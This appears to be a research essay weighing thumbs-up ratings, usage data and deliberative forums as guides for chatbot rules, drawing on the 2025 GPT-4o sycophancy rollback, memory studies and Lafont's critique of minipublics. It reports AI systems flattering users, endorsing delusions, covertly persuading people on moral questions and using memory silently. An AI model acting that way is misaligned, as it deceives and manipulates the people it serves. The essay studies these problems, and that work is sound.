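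The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. Besides flattering users, the new model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI believes that the thumbs data it had added to training, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how a small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 7 on the main signal and 4 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 8. If thumbs count with weight w, the totals are

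honest: 7 + 4w

flattering: 6 + 8w

The honest answer scores higher when w is below 0.25. At 0.2 it leads 7.8 to 7.6, and at 0.3 it trails 8.2 to 8.4. Moving w across 0.25 during training can change the model's behavior in many conversations, even if no user's taste has changed.

OpenAI had also changed how the model handled memory and recent information, so the episode wasn't a controlled test of thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

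In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That remedy still relies on users' reactions, though slower ones. OpenAI later committed to holding back releases over problems with a model's behavior even when user tests look good, which gives people inside the company the power to overrule those reactions.

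### Why continued use is ambiguous

Continued use takes time, but people sometimes regret how they spend their time. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan treat a user as having two sets of preferences. Her forward-looking preferences determine whether she opens the app, while her impulsive ones can keep her there after she has got what she came for.

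A simplified version of their model works for a chatbot. Suppose a user gets n useful replies, each worth v to her, and reading any reply costs her w in time. Once the useful replies run out, impulse carries her on to another one with probability p, and then to another with the same probability. The expected number of extra replies is

p + p² + p³ + … = p / (1 − p)

so that

replies read = n + p / (1 − p)

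benefit to her = n(v − w) − w × p / (1 − p)

With v = 3 and w = 1, three chatbots compare as follows.

| Chatbot | n | p | Replies read | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Same answers, each ending with a teaser | 4 | 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
| More useful answers | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |

Adding the teasers doubles usage but halves the benefit. The third chatbot benefits the user four times as much as the second, but the company counts the same number of replies from both.

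If p rises to 0.9 in the second row, she reads 13 replies on average and her benefit falls to −1. If she expects this, she stops opening the app. Her return the next day is therefore better evidence of benefit than a long session, but it shows only that she expects to gain something, and she would return to all three chatbots in the table. In the model, her forward-looking preferences also count as the real ones. Someone who shares Zuckerberg's trust in what users do could object that an evening of idle conversation need not be a mistake.

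Using a chatbot can also change what people want. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, before being randomly assigned to one. People found the AI's support better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. Yet five minutes with it made people more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a human. In a 28-day study of 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations moved preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the subject was personal. Some of these people may have learned that the AI was better than they had feared, and others may have formed a habit, but usage data would look the same in both cases.

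Conversations sometimes continue because something has gone wrong. *Characterizing the spiral*, a paper on delusions associated with AI, cites research by Moore and colleagues in which conversations were longer when chatbots endorsed users' delusions. This is only a correlation, and a longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to endorse a delusion. Still, a company that measured success by conversation length would count these conversations among its best.

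In ordinary situations too, a more engaging chatbot can give less effective advice. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, had 158 people play someone about to do something unwise, such as ordering a burger and fries, and gave them advice from a chatbot. Polite advice was the most persuasive, but people found it dull. A chatbot that let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself engaged them more but persuaded them less.

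One person's reactions may favor different chatbots. Kirk and colleagues recorded which of four chatbots each participant wrote to first and which they wrote to most. These choices matched the participant's stated favorite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for picking at random. Ratings matched the amount people said they would pay in 72.3% of cases. The participants were being paid to try all four chatbots, so which ones they used may have had little to do with which they liked. Usage at home might reveal more, but a company can't assume that usage and ratings measure the same preference.

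### Who complains

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users protested loudly online, and many described the old model as a friend or a creative partner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, though not the version it had withdrawn in April. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would permanently retire the model from ChatGPT, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

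People complain when they have lost something they care about and know whom to blame. Those who liked GPT-5 better, or didn't notice the change, had little reason to post. Suppose a company with a million users makes a change that 2% of them hate and 60% slightly prefer. If one in ten of those who hate it complains, and one in ten thousand of those who prefer it writes to say thanks, the company will get 2,000 complaints and 60 messages of thanks, even though 30 times as many users prefer the change as hate it.

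The company still shouldn't ignore the complaints. They show how strongly people feel, which a headcount leaves out, and losing a source of comfort may hurt one person more than a slightly better model helps thirty. The 0.1% figure also understates how many people liked GPT-4o in August, because by January they had to pay for it and select it from a menu, and some had probably given up. Some users' silence is also hard to interpret, since someone the model had encouraged in a bad decision might have been better off without it but was unlikely to write in and say so.

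Complaints also depend on what the company has just done. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines users' posts about ChatGPT's sycophancy. Some users objected that it never pushed back, so its approval meant nothing, and one worried that it encouraged people to cut themselves off from friends. Others valued the validation and used the chatbot as a kind of therapist. Both groups are always present, but the first complains when an update makes the model more flattering, and the second when a warmer model is taken away. A company that always gave in to the latest protest would keep switching between satisfying one group and satisfying the other.

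### Faults that nobody thought to ask about

One advantage of reactions over forums and surveys is that users can react to anything a chatbot does. Participants in a forum rate the proposals in front of them, and a survey covers only the questions its designers thought of. If a chatbot forgets a user's nut allergy and suggests a walnut cake, she can press thumbs-down at once, even if no organizer wrote a proposal about forgetting.

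The GPT-4o update is an example of this and also a warning about thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI missed the problem in testing, and it became clear only after two days of real use, with feedback from far more people than had tried the model before release. The company also realized how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work.

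User reactions are more reliable for finding faults than as a training target. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Someone can then read the conversation to see whether the chatbot made a mistake or just told the user something unwelcome. Training that rewards predicted approval has no such check, so it discourages both.

Users can report only the faults they notice and mind. They may notice flattery but enjoy it. If a chatbot remembers things about them without telling them, they won't complain until it mentions something they never expected it to keep.

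## Whether reactions and deliberated judgments conflict on the same question

The clearest conflict seems to be over chatbots that draw on what users have said before without telling them. Users presumably enjoy the answers this produces, but opinion in Meta's 2023 forum turned against the practice. That users enjoy such answers was only a guess until researchers tested it.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study of 87 people who built profiles of themselves from their ChatGPT histories. A model answered their real queries twice, once with relevant memories and once without, and they picked the answer they would rather receive. When the model was told to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When it was told to bring in personal details whenever possible, they preferred the answer with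 memory in 34.6% and the one without in 49.3%.

It isn't clear that users' reactions favor memory. The researchers showed people only the pairs in which memory had changed the answer most, which may have included many where the model overused memory. The result also depended on the model. With ordinary instructions, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory (48.1% to 36.5%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro's without it (59.5% to 30.7%).

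The table lists this alongside the evidence on five other topics. The deliberated judgments come from the 2023 forum results that Chang and colleagues published. They are Americans' average ratings on a 0-to-10 scale, before and after the weekend, unless the entry gives percentages or names another country.

| Topic | What reactions favor | What deliberated judgments favor | Do they conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
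| Disclosure | Fewer refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers, which lower ratings by 2.14 points (Chen and colleagues) | Some notice, but not constantly: support for a reminder with every reply fell from 34% to 19%, and for none from 6% to 3% | Possibly agree; nobody measured ratings of notice alone |
| Memory | No clear preference: 38.7% with, 41.9% without (*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*) | Against silent use (5.11 → 4.15), for use with notice and deletion (6.98 → 7.50) | None shown; different questions |
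| Human-likeness | Friendlier answers: +1.11 rating points per point of friendliness (Kirk and colleagues) | Against it without notice (3.30 → 2.76), mildly for it with notice (5.56 → 5.66) | Apparent conflict only |
| Emotional support | AI support, if people chose it themselves (Shi and colleagues) | Mildly for responding to emotional cues with notice (6.01 → 6.13) | Broadly agree, on different questions |
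| Flattery | Answers that endorse the user, rated 9% higher (Cheng and colleagues) | Not measured | Unknown |
| Offensive content | Not measured directly; less consistent raters judge requests about 13 points less harmful (Ghafouri and colleagues) | Split on entertaining characters (Germany: 4.88 → 4.86) | Unknown |

No row shows a conflict between reactions and deliberated judgments on the same question.

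### Liking an answer and opposing the rule

It helps to work out what a real conflict over memory would look like. Suppose an answer that draws on the March conversation is worth 3 points to the user with the nut allergy. A notice each time is a slight nuisance, worth −1, and having the chatbot do it behind her back is worth −5. Her options are then

no memory: 0

memory with notice: 3 − 1 = 2

silent memory: 3 − 5 = −2

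If a pollster asks her about the rule, she supports memory with notice and opposes silent memory. But when the chatbot gives her the cake recipe, she doesn't know it is remembering anything, so she counts only the 3 and taps the thumbs-up. Her tap and her vote follow from the same preferences, so deliberation didn't have to change any of the numbers. She might have voted the same way in a one-minute poll.

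Her reaction and her judgment would conflict only if she knew about the memory, chose the silent version over the one with notice, and still voted against the silent version. Even then, she might be voting on behalf of people who know less about chatbots than she does.

The 87 people in the memory study knew what the model could draw on because they had put the profiles together themselves. Their choices are therefore better informed than an ordinary thumbs-up, but we can't use them to learn whether people mind a model using memory without their knowledge. The participants were also all ChatGPT users, while many people in the forum had never used a chatbot.

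On human-likeness, snap reactions and deliberated judgments mostly agree when they concern the same question. People who rewarded friendlier answers knew they were rating AI models, so their ratings should be compared with views on the forum's proposal for humanlike chatbots that tell users they are AI. Americans mildly supported that proposal before and after deliberating. Some disagreement could remain, because a user rates whether the friendliness suits her, while a forum participant may be thinking of lonely people or children.

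The evidence on disclosure is weaker than it looks because Chen and colleagues counted refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers together, so a low rating may mean that the user wanted help and didn't get it. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a better design for a related question. Raters compared the same pairs of advertisements in chatbot answers, with and without a label on the ads. Researchers could test memory disclosure the same way by adding a line to half of the answers, such as "I left out almonds because of the allergy you mentioned in March". If the line lowered ratings, reactions would conflict with the forum's preference for a notice.

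The reactions and deliberated judgments in the table agree only loosely on emotional support. Liking a comforting conversation doesn't show that someone thinks chatbots should respond to everyone's emotional cues, and neither kind of evidence covers what happens if someone comes to rely on the chatbot.

I would most expect a conflict over flattery, but the 2023 forum had no proposal about it. The closest proposals concerned emotional cues and conversational tactics. Few people would vote for a chatbot that misleads them to please them, whether they had deliberated or were answering a quick poll, so any gap between their reactions to flattery and their judgments about it might have nothing to do with deliberation.

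Views on offensive content depend even more on the exact question. The forum asked separately about characters meant to entertain, assistants, and all chatbots if users are informed. Someone could accept rudeness from a comedy character but object to it from a tax assistant. Chang and colleagues also found that non-users were much less willing than users to let chatbots be offensive, so a gap between reactions and deliberated judgments could reflect who answered.

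The verdict that the ratings favor also depends on which raters are counted and how the request is worded. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the less consistent raters from a dataset on harmful requests, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the requests. Among pairs of requests that meant the same thing, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

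### When people rate the same chatbot again

Asking the same people twice is a stronger test than comparing topics. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 200 people a shopping task with a requirement, such as 8K screen resolution. Participants could learn about the products only by asking a chatbot. They decided whether to buy, then rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

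Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account. (Another AI model supplied the ratings for training.)

| Chatbot trained on | Rating at once | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

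People's first ratings barely distinguished the two chatbots, even though one of them led many people to buy the wrong thing. This is good evidence that snap reactions can mislead a company. But learning one fact lowered the rating by more than a point, without any discussion. The shopping task also had a right answer, unlike a dispute over privacy and convenience. A buyer will usually notice that her screen isn't 8K, whereas a user may never find out that a chatbot keeps her conversations.

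In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed eight people through two weeks of ordinary chatbot use. A browser extension prompted them to rate a conversation when it ended. If they later opened an email on a similar subject, the extension showed them the conversation again and prompted them to say whether they would now rate it differently. They rated 71 conversations twice, with an average of 44 hours between ratings.

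| Quality | Ratings that changed | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 54 | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 15 | 0 |

Second thoughts were mostly less favorable, but only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045). Clarity ratings fell 29 times and never rose, so a p-value of 0.068 seems high. The test gives this value when four people all move in the same direction, so the study probably compared each person's averages, and the 29 falls may come from about four people. Asking people whether they would change a rating may also encourage them to change it, and the study had no control group.

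The interviews help explain the changes. One participant, relying on the chatbot, had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer existed. Another said that answering the repeated surveys made her notice how affirming the chatbot was and conclude that she "shouldn't take every feedback too high". She is only one person, but a defender of deliberation would predict this kind of change in how people judge flattery, and it happened without group discussion.

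### How much answers change anyway

People also change their answers when nothing in particular has happened in between. Ten participants in the memory study judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. So if a third of such judgments changed after a forum, the forum itself might have had no effect.

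Research on moral judgments for use in AI systems supports the same conclusion. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), researchers asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, repeating the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. Keswani and colleagues used a similar design in their larger study, where up to a fifth of answers differed from a person's usual choice. The researchers wanted to know whether such judgments would give an AI a stable target for training.

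Those changes had no common direction, but some people came to rely more on the factor that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and wanted to finish. A company should follow the later answers if the first explanation is right and the earlier ones if the second is. Slower answers were also slightly less stable, even after the researchers adjusted for how hard each person found the case.

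A later judgment isn't necessarily more reflective either. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. It argued for leniency if they had rated an act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

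| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

A company that saw only the final ratings might mistake them for settled convictions. Asking participants wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because they found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one.

The size of these effects is less certain than it looks, because the chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway. Average ratings barely changed after neutral conversations, but that doesn't rule out drift, since high and low ratings would move in opposite directions and cancel out in the average. Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this kind of drift, known as regression to the mean.

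### Debate and discussion

Several studies come closer to deliberation because people heard arguments after their first judgment and before their second. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject was true. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, one defending each statement, and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one statement, the share did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

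Part of the improvement may not be due to the debate. With two options, people who guessed again at random would be right half the time, so a group that started at 41.3% could gain nearly nine points that way, but it wouldn't reach 57.6%.

In another version, the researchers combined several people's answers in a weighted vote, and accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The people voted independently, so the gain can't have come from discussion.

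People who label data for AI systems sometimes discuss their disagreements. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), crowdworkers who disagreed about a text's toxicity met one or two others in an online chat and wrote a guideline together. Five of these guidelines were then added to the instructions for other annotators. This resembles what a company wants from a forum, because people move from particular cases to a rule. But the study measured how the guidelines affected *other* people's judgments, not whether the people who wrote them changed how they react to a chatbot.

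*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labeling, concludes that discussing labels and sharing reasons improves accuracy. That may well be true when a label can be right or wrong, but accuracy is harder to define when the question is whether a comedian chatbot should be allowed to offend people.

Agreement can also rise for reasons that have little to do with persuasion. *DeliChess* (2026) reports on 12 people who learned to label messages from group chats about chess puzzles. At first, they matched a reference on all three labels for 35.3% of messages. After they revised their work with the reference as a guide, they matched it for 83.8%. If annotators revise their labels during a discussion, it matters whether they heard a reason or just learned which answer the organizers wanted.

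Among studies of chatbot answers, STELA came closest to the right design, with private ratings before and after discussion but no control group.

*DeliberationBench* has a control group and relevant questions, but replaces small-group discussion with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss either a policy topic or travel with one of six AI models. Half of the 12 policy topics came from the 2023 Meta forum, including chatbot memory and offensive content. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. They tended to shift opinion on the forum's proposals in the same direction as the forum itself had (p = 0.01), while conversations about travel showed no such pattern (p = 0.26). People's opinions on the policies also moved slightly further apart, whereas they had moved closer together in the original polls.

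When participants rated their conversations, they scored GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, but it changed their opinions about as much. How well people liked a discussion partner was therefore a poor predictor of its influence. These ratings can't be compared with participants' opinions on silent memory, because participants rated how accurate or enjoyable the conversation was, not whether the chatbot had used their past conversations properly.

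No known study compares a group's ratings of a chatbot's answers with the same group's deliberated judgments about the rule behind those answers.

### The missing experiment

A decisive experiment would vary how people judge independently of what they judge. Participants would first use the same chatbot for two weeks, so it had real conversations to remember. The researchers would then randomly assign them to four groups and ask every group about silent memory.

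| | One answer | General rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Sees an answer that used an old conversation without notice and says at once whether this was acceptable | Says at once whether chatbots should be allowed to do this |
| Deliberated | Reads a briefing and discusses the answer before judging it | Reads the same briefing and discusses the rule before judging it |

Call the shares who approve F₁ and D₁ for one answer, and Fᵣ and Dᵣ for the rule, where F means fast and D deliberated. A company that compares its ratings with a forum sees only F₁ and Dᵣ. The experiment would split that gap in two:

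Dᵣ − F₁ = (Fᵣ − F₁) + (Dᵣ − Fᵣ)

The first bracket is the effect of asking about a rule instead of an answer, and the second is the effect of deliberation. Suppose F₁ is 70%, Fᵣ is 50%, D₁ is 60% and Dᵣ is 30%. The gap is then 40 points, and a quick poll about the rule would have shown half of it.

The split also depends on which step comes first. Deliberation lowers approval of the single answer by 10 points and approval of the rule by 20, so it accounts for a quarter of the gap if it comes first and half if it comes second. The researchers should report both figures, because the difference between them would show whether deliberation affects general principles more than particular cases.

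These four groups all know that the chatbot used an old conversation, but people who tap a thumbs-up often don't. A fifth group should therefore rate the answer without being told. If its approval were much higher than F₁, lack of information would explain part of the gap between ratings and forums, as it did in the shopping study.

The answers would also have to appear on screen in the same way. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that when the same text appeared all at once rather than gradually, people were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete and 12 points more likely to call it superficial. A difference like that could easily be mistaken for an effect of deliberation.

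The fast groups should answer again when the deliberating groups finish, so that researchers can subtract ordinary changes of mind. Everyone should answer once more after at least two weeks. Teng and colleagues cite earlier research in which conformity usually faded within about three days, so a shift that lasted longer would be harder to attribute to conformity.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups, the researchers would need about

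2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.10² ≈ 392 people in each

People who talk to each other become more alike in their answers, so the deliberating groups need more people. If 5% of the variation in answers is between discussion groups of ten, each deliberating group needs 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45 times as many people, or about 570. The five groups would then need about 2,300 people in total, which is more than took part in the 2023 forum but far fewer than in the one on virtual worlds. Detecting a 10-point difference between the two effects of deliberation would take about twice as many people.

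Finally, the researchers should record what people do afterwards. For a month, participants could choose between no memory, memory with notice and silent memory. The starting setting should be random, because many people never change a default. If people who rejected silent memory after deliberating switched it off more often than people who rejected it in a quick poll, opinions formed through deliberation would be better predictors of what people choose for themselves.

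If the voters left silent memory on, their votes could still be sincere. Someone who now knows about it may be happy to have it on her own phone and still think a company should tell everyone else.

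## What each kind of evidence can justify in a rule for AI

A company can't wait for that experiment before deciding whether its chatbot may use old conversations. If its only evidence is the 2023 forum, where 51.8% of American participants ended up opposing silent memory and 34.0% favored it, the company knows what 393 people thought after a weekend. To base a rule for everyone on that, the company must also assume that people who weren't there have some reason to accept the result, that the forum considered the right proposals, and that the answer still fits the product.

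### Why people who stayed home should accept the result

In *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against letting minipublics make political decisions. Defenders describe a minipublic as a mirror, because its members resemble the population, and as a filter, because deliberation replaces raw opinions with considered ones. Lafont argues that neither description justifies giving a minipublic that power.

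1. Suppose people should accept the result because the filter makes it better. Then organizers have no reason to insist on a mirror. They might get better decisions still by adding experts or foreigners, or by removing people with a stake in the outcome, as courts do with jurors.
2. Suppose people should accept the result because the members are like them. The members still disagree after deliberating, though. Someone who stayed home can't tell whether she would have joined the majority or the minority, since both heard the same arguments.
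3. Combining the two claims doesn't help, because the more deliberation changes the members' opinions, the less they resemble the public that didn't deliberate.

Lafont writes that a person who trusts Oxfam on poverty can't also trust the Chamber of Commerce when it recommends the opposite. A random sample contains people from both camps, so the fact that its members are "like us" is no reason to trust whichever camp wins.

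In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, a later reply to her critics, Lafont (2020) defines *blind deference* as deferring to someone without any reason to expect their decision to match the one you would make if you had the relevant information. Ignorance alone doesn't make deference blind, since a user who knows nothing about data storage can still have reason to follow a privacy group that shares her values. But if the user follows a forum only because most of its members voted one way, Lafont thinks that, for all the user knows, the forum's decision may or may not match the one she would make if she were informed.

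This seems too strong. Among the Americans who took a side on silent memory after deliberating, the share opposed was

51.8 / (51.8 + 34.0) ≈ 60%

If the forum mirrored the public, someone with no idea where she would have ended up if she had taken part had a 60% chance of joining the opponents. That gives her a weak reason to go along with them. The political theorist Robert Goodin imagined a similar case, in which a citizen accepts a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gets people their way more often than any other rule. Lafont concedes that this citizen wouldn't be deferring blindly.

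The 60% applies only to someone who knows nothing about her own likely view. Chatbot users at the forum were more favorable to memory than non-users, so a daily user is less likely to agree with the majority. Organizers can help by publishing each group's results and the main arguments. But Lafont points out that people who check a forum's reasons against their own values are trusting themselves rather than the forum.

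Fishkin is content with that because he thinks a well-run minipublic produces reasons that others can examine, so nobody has to follow it blindly. His example is a 2011 Deliberative Poll in Japan on replacing the state pension system with individual investment funds. Support fell from 69% to 29%, clearly because people didn't want to carry the investment risk themselves. He adds that a government has to decide somehow, and that an ordinary poll leaves out nearly everyone too. Few people would want a judge to use a jury's vote from before the trial instead of its vote afterwards.

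The jury comparison helps a policymaker choose between two samples. It helps less with decisions about silent memory, because researchers haven't established which arguments turned people against it. A company could tell the public that participants changed their minds, but couldn't explain why.

Shao Ming Lee (2024), in *Empowered Mini-Publics*, disputes Lafont's claim that deliberation turns participants into a kind of elite. Anyone can become informed by taking a class or joining a reading group, and nobody would say they had stopped being an ordinary citizen. Members of a minipublic soon return to their normal lives under the rules they made, and people outside it had the same chance of being selected. Lee argues that decision-making power doesn't make members an elite either, since elected representatives have it too and Lafont accepts the need for them. Members can also be accountable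 without facing reelection, for instance by publishing a report that explains their decision. In ancient Athens, magistrates chosen by lot had to account for their conduct when their terms ended. Lee also accuses Lafont of a double standard, because her own alternatives, judicial review and minipublics without binding power, fail the test of legitimacy that she applies to minipublics with binding power.

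Lee's defense fits a national assembly better than it fits Meta's forums. YouGov recruited from people who had signed up for survey panels, so most of the public had no chance of selection. The participants also never explained their decision to anyone, because they answered privately and Meta decided what to do next.

Lafont's objection applies less strongly to companies because it concerns laws, which the state can force people to obey. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's rules can often use another chatbot. But an employee whose firm has chosen the chatbot can't easily avoid its rules, and neither can the user's sister, whose illness came up in the March conversation.

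A company that follows its most active users faces a harder version of the same objection. These users don't mirror the public, haven't heard the other side and give no reasons. Most don't know that they are helping to set a rule. Suppose 100 heavy users each leave 20 ratings of a feature, 80% of them favorable, while 900 light users leave one rating each, 30% favorable. The two ways of counting give

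share of ratings: (1,600 + 270) / 2,900 ≈ 64%

share of people: (80 + 270) / 1,000 = 35%

The company can correct this by counting each person once, but it still won't hear from people who never rate anything.

Defenders of ratings can argue that, unlike a forum, ratings let each user's reactions shape only her own chatbot, so nobody has to defer to anyone else. This works well for tone or length, but it can't work for silent memory, because a user can't choose whether to be told about something she has never heard of.

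Lafont thinks minorities can use minipublics to contest a settled majority opinion, by showing that a representative sample adopted the minority's view once it was informed. The result should restart public debate rather than end it. By that standard, the 2023 forum gave Meta a good reason to reconsider silent memory, and to explain its decision publicly if it allowed it, but didn't entitle the company to announce that the public had decided.

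### Who writes the proposals

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines why Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each commissioned a deliberative project, what remit each company set (the question and the scope of the answer), and what came of the project. The remit matters when interpreting the outcome because participants can only settle what the sponsor has asked.

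Meta's 2022 pilot on climate misinformation gave participants a narrow remit. According to the Behavioural Insights Team, which designed the pilot's assemblies, participants heard from experts over three days, including on Meta's existing policies, and then voted on "a bounded set of options", one of which was that Meta should educate and inform people. Participants could raise other ideas in discussion but couldn't vote for them.

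The later forums used ratings, which give participants a little more freedom because they can give every proposal a zero, but they still can't add one. Suppose the public would rate silent memory at 4 out of 10, memory with notice at 7, and opt-in memory at 8.5. If the organizers leave out opt-in memory, the forum will correctly report that people support memory with notice. The company can then turn on memory with notice for everyone and cite the forum, although people would have preferred opt-in memory. More time or better discussion wouldn't make up for the missing proposal.

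In the other companies' exercises, the organizers influenced the process at different points. Moderators shortened the list of rules that the public wrote for Anthropic, Google DeepMind's researchers chose the sample conversations, and OpenAI decided which of its own rules to reconsider.

Meta says it picks topics that are significant, difficult and broad enough to affect a whole area of policy, "not just a single product". These criteria rule out trivial questions, but they may also keep people from judging a particular Meta product that they object to.

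When Meta announced its first forum on generative AI, Connected by Data's *tim weeknotes* (2023) observed that technology firms were turning to deliberation to help with "developing, or legitimating" their approaches. The results of one forum rarely show which of these a company is doing. A sponsor that only wanted approval would probably avoid proposals that might embarrass it, so Meta deserves credit for having silent memory on the agenda.

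*Agentic Analysis for Agentic Infrastructure*, a 2026 study of how communities and companies set technical standards for AI agents, suggests regular audits of what nobody is discussing, because topics missing from the agenda "become embedded defaults". Forum organizers should do the same, and user complaints are a good place to start. If thousands of people object that a chatbot brought up a dead relative, the next forum should include a proposal about it, even if the sponsor wouldn't have thought of one.

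### What the companies changed

In its account of its forums, Meta names one product change: mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual spaces. Meta says its 2022 forum on virtual worlds "played a direct role" in the decision to offer it. Anyone can confirm that the tool exists, but would need a record of what Meta had planned beforehand to check whether the forum led to it.

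The same account includes no example of a change that came from the forums on generative AI, even though the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced after the 2024 forum that Meta would disclose more about how it acts on results. The lab also planned to call past participants and tell them how Meta had responded. Meta says the results may influence several decisions over time because forums often deal with long-term questions. This is plausible, but it makes the influence nearly impossible to test. A company could publish its current rule before the next forum and say which result would lead it to change the rule.

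*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic used one clause of the public constitution from its experiment to train a deployed model. But a small internal team wrote the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, with input from the model and some outside experts. Landemore criticizes the company for this, since its own researchers had shown that public input was workable.

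She is also disappointed in OpenAI, whose 2023 program on democratic input she advised. The program funded ten teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants to build prototypes, but she thinks it never led to anything close to what the company's reach would allow. OpenAI's later survey did lead to changes in its Model Spec. These changes are the easiest of all to verify, because anyone can compare versions of the public document. Finding out whether the chatbot then behaves differently requires testing the model.

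### How much power a process has

Ovadya and colleagues offer a scale for comparing such exercises, called the Democracy Levels. They borrowed the idea from the levels of automation for self-driving cars, but their scale tracks the step-by-step transfer of control from a company or government to a democratic process, rather than from a driver to a machine. For a rule about chatbot memory, the levels would look like this.

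| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| L0 | The company writes the rule alone |
| L1 | The company holds a forum when it wants to, chooses the question and interprets the answer |
| L2 | The forum produces a rule that takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| L3 | The forum's rule is binding if it is feasible and within the remit |
| L4 | A set condition, such as a new kind of memory, automatically triggers a binding forum |
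| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such forums |

By these definitions, Meta's forums are at L1. A company can be at different levels for different decisions, so it could bind itself on decisions about memory while keeping control of those about tone.

The levels describe formal power, which can differ from influence. Ovadya and colleagues count a process as democratic only if participants have a kind of equality at some essential stage, and thumbs-up ratings don't qualify. Yet once a company trains on ratings, the ratings change the model without anyone approving each change, whereas a forum's results change it only if several teams agree to use them. The thumbs data in OpenAI's April 2025 update probably affected more conversations than any forum has.

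A higher level isn't always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company could bind itself to a badly made decision if participants were uninformed or unrepresentative, or if someone manipulated the process. They therefore assess quality separately from level, along with whether the company can commit itself and whether the public trusts the arrangement. The 2023 forum had less than ten minutes for each proposal, which is too little for binding decisions on all 38. Spending the whole weekend on three proposals about memory would better justify L2, where the company can still refuse but must follow a known procedure.

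### Speed, scale and when a judgment expires

Landemore thinks weekend forums of a thousand people are too small for decisions about AI, and that full citizens' assemblies may be too slow. She proposes working in three tiers.

First, AI companies would use their chatbots to ask users worldwide what AI should do and never do, and models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months. Next, people would discuss and correct the draft online, with AI facilitators. Finally, local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify or replace the draft. If time ran out before then, the draft would still be available. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the constitution would have no court to enforce it, but governments and campaigners could cite it.

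AI companies can reach many more people than the 2023 forum did. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and in 2025 Anthropic used an AI to interview nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. The forum had 1,545 participants and lasted a weekend, after months of preparation.

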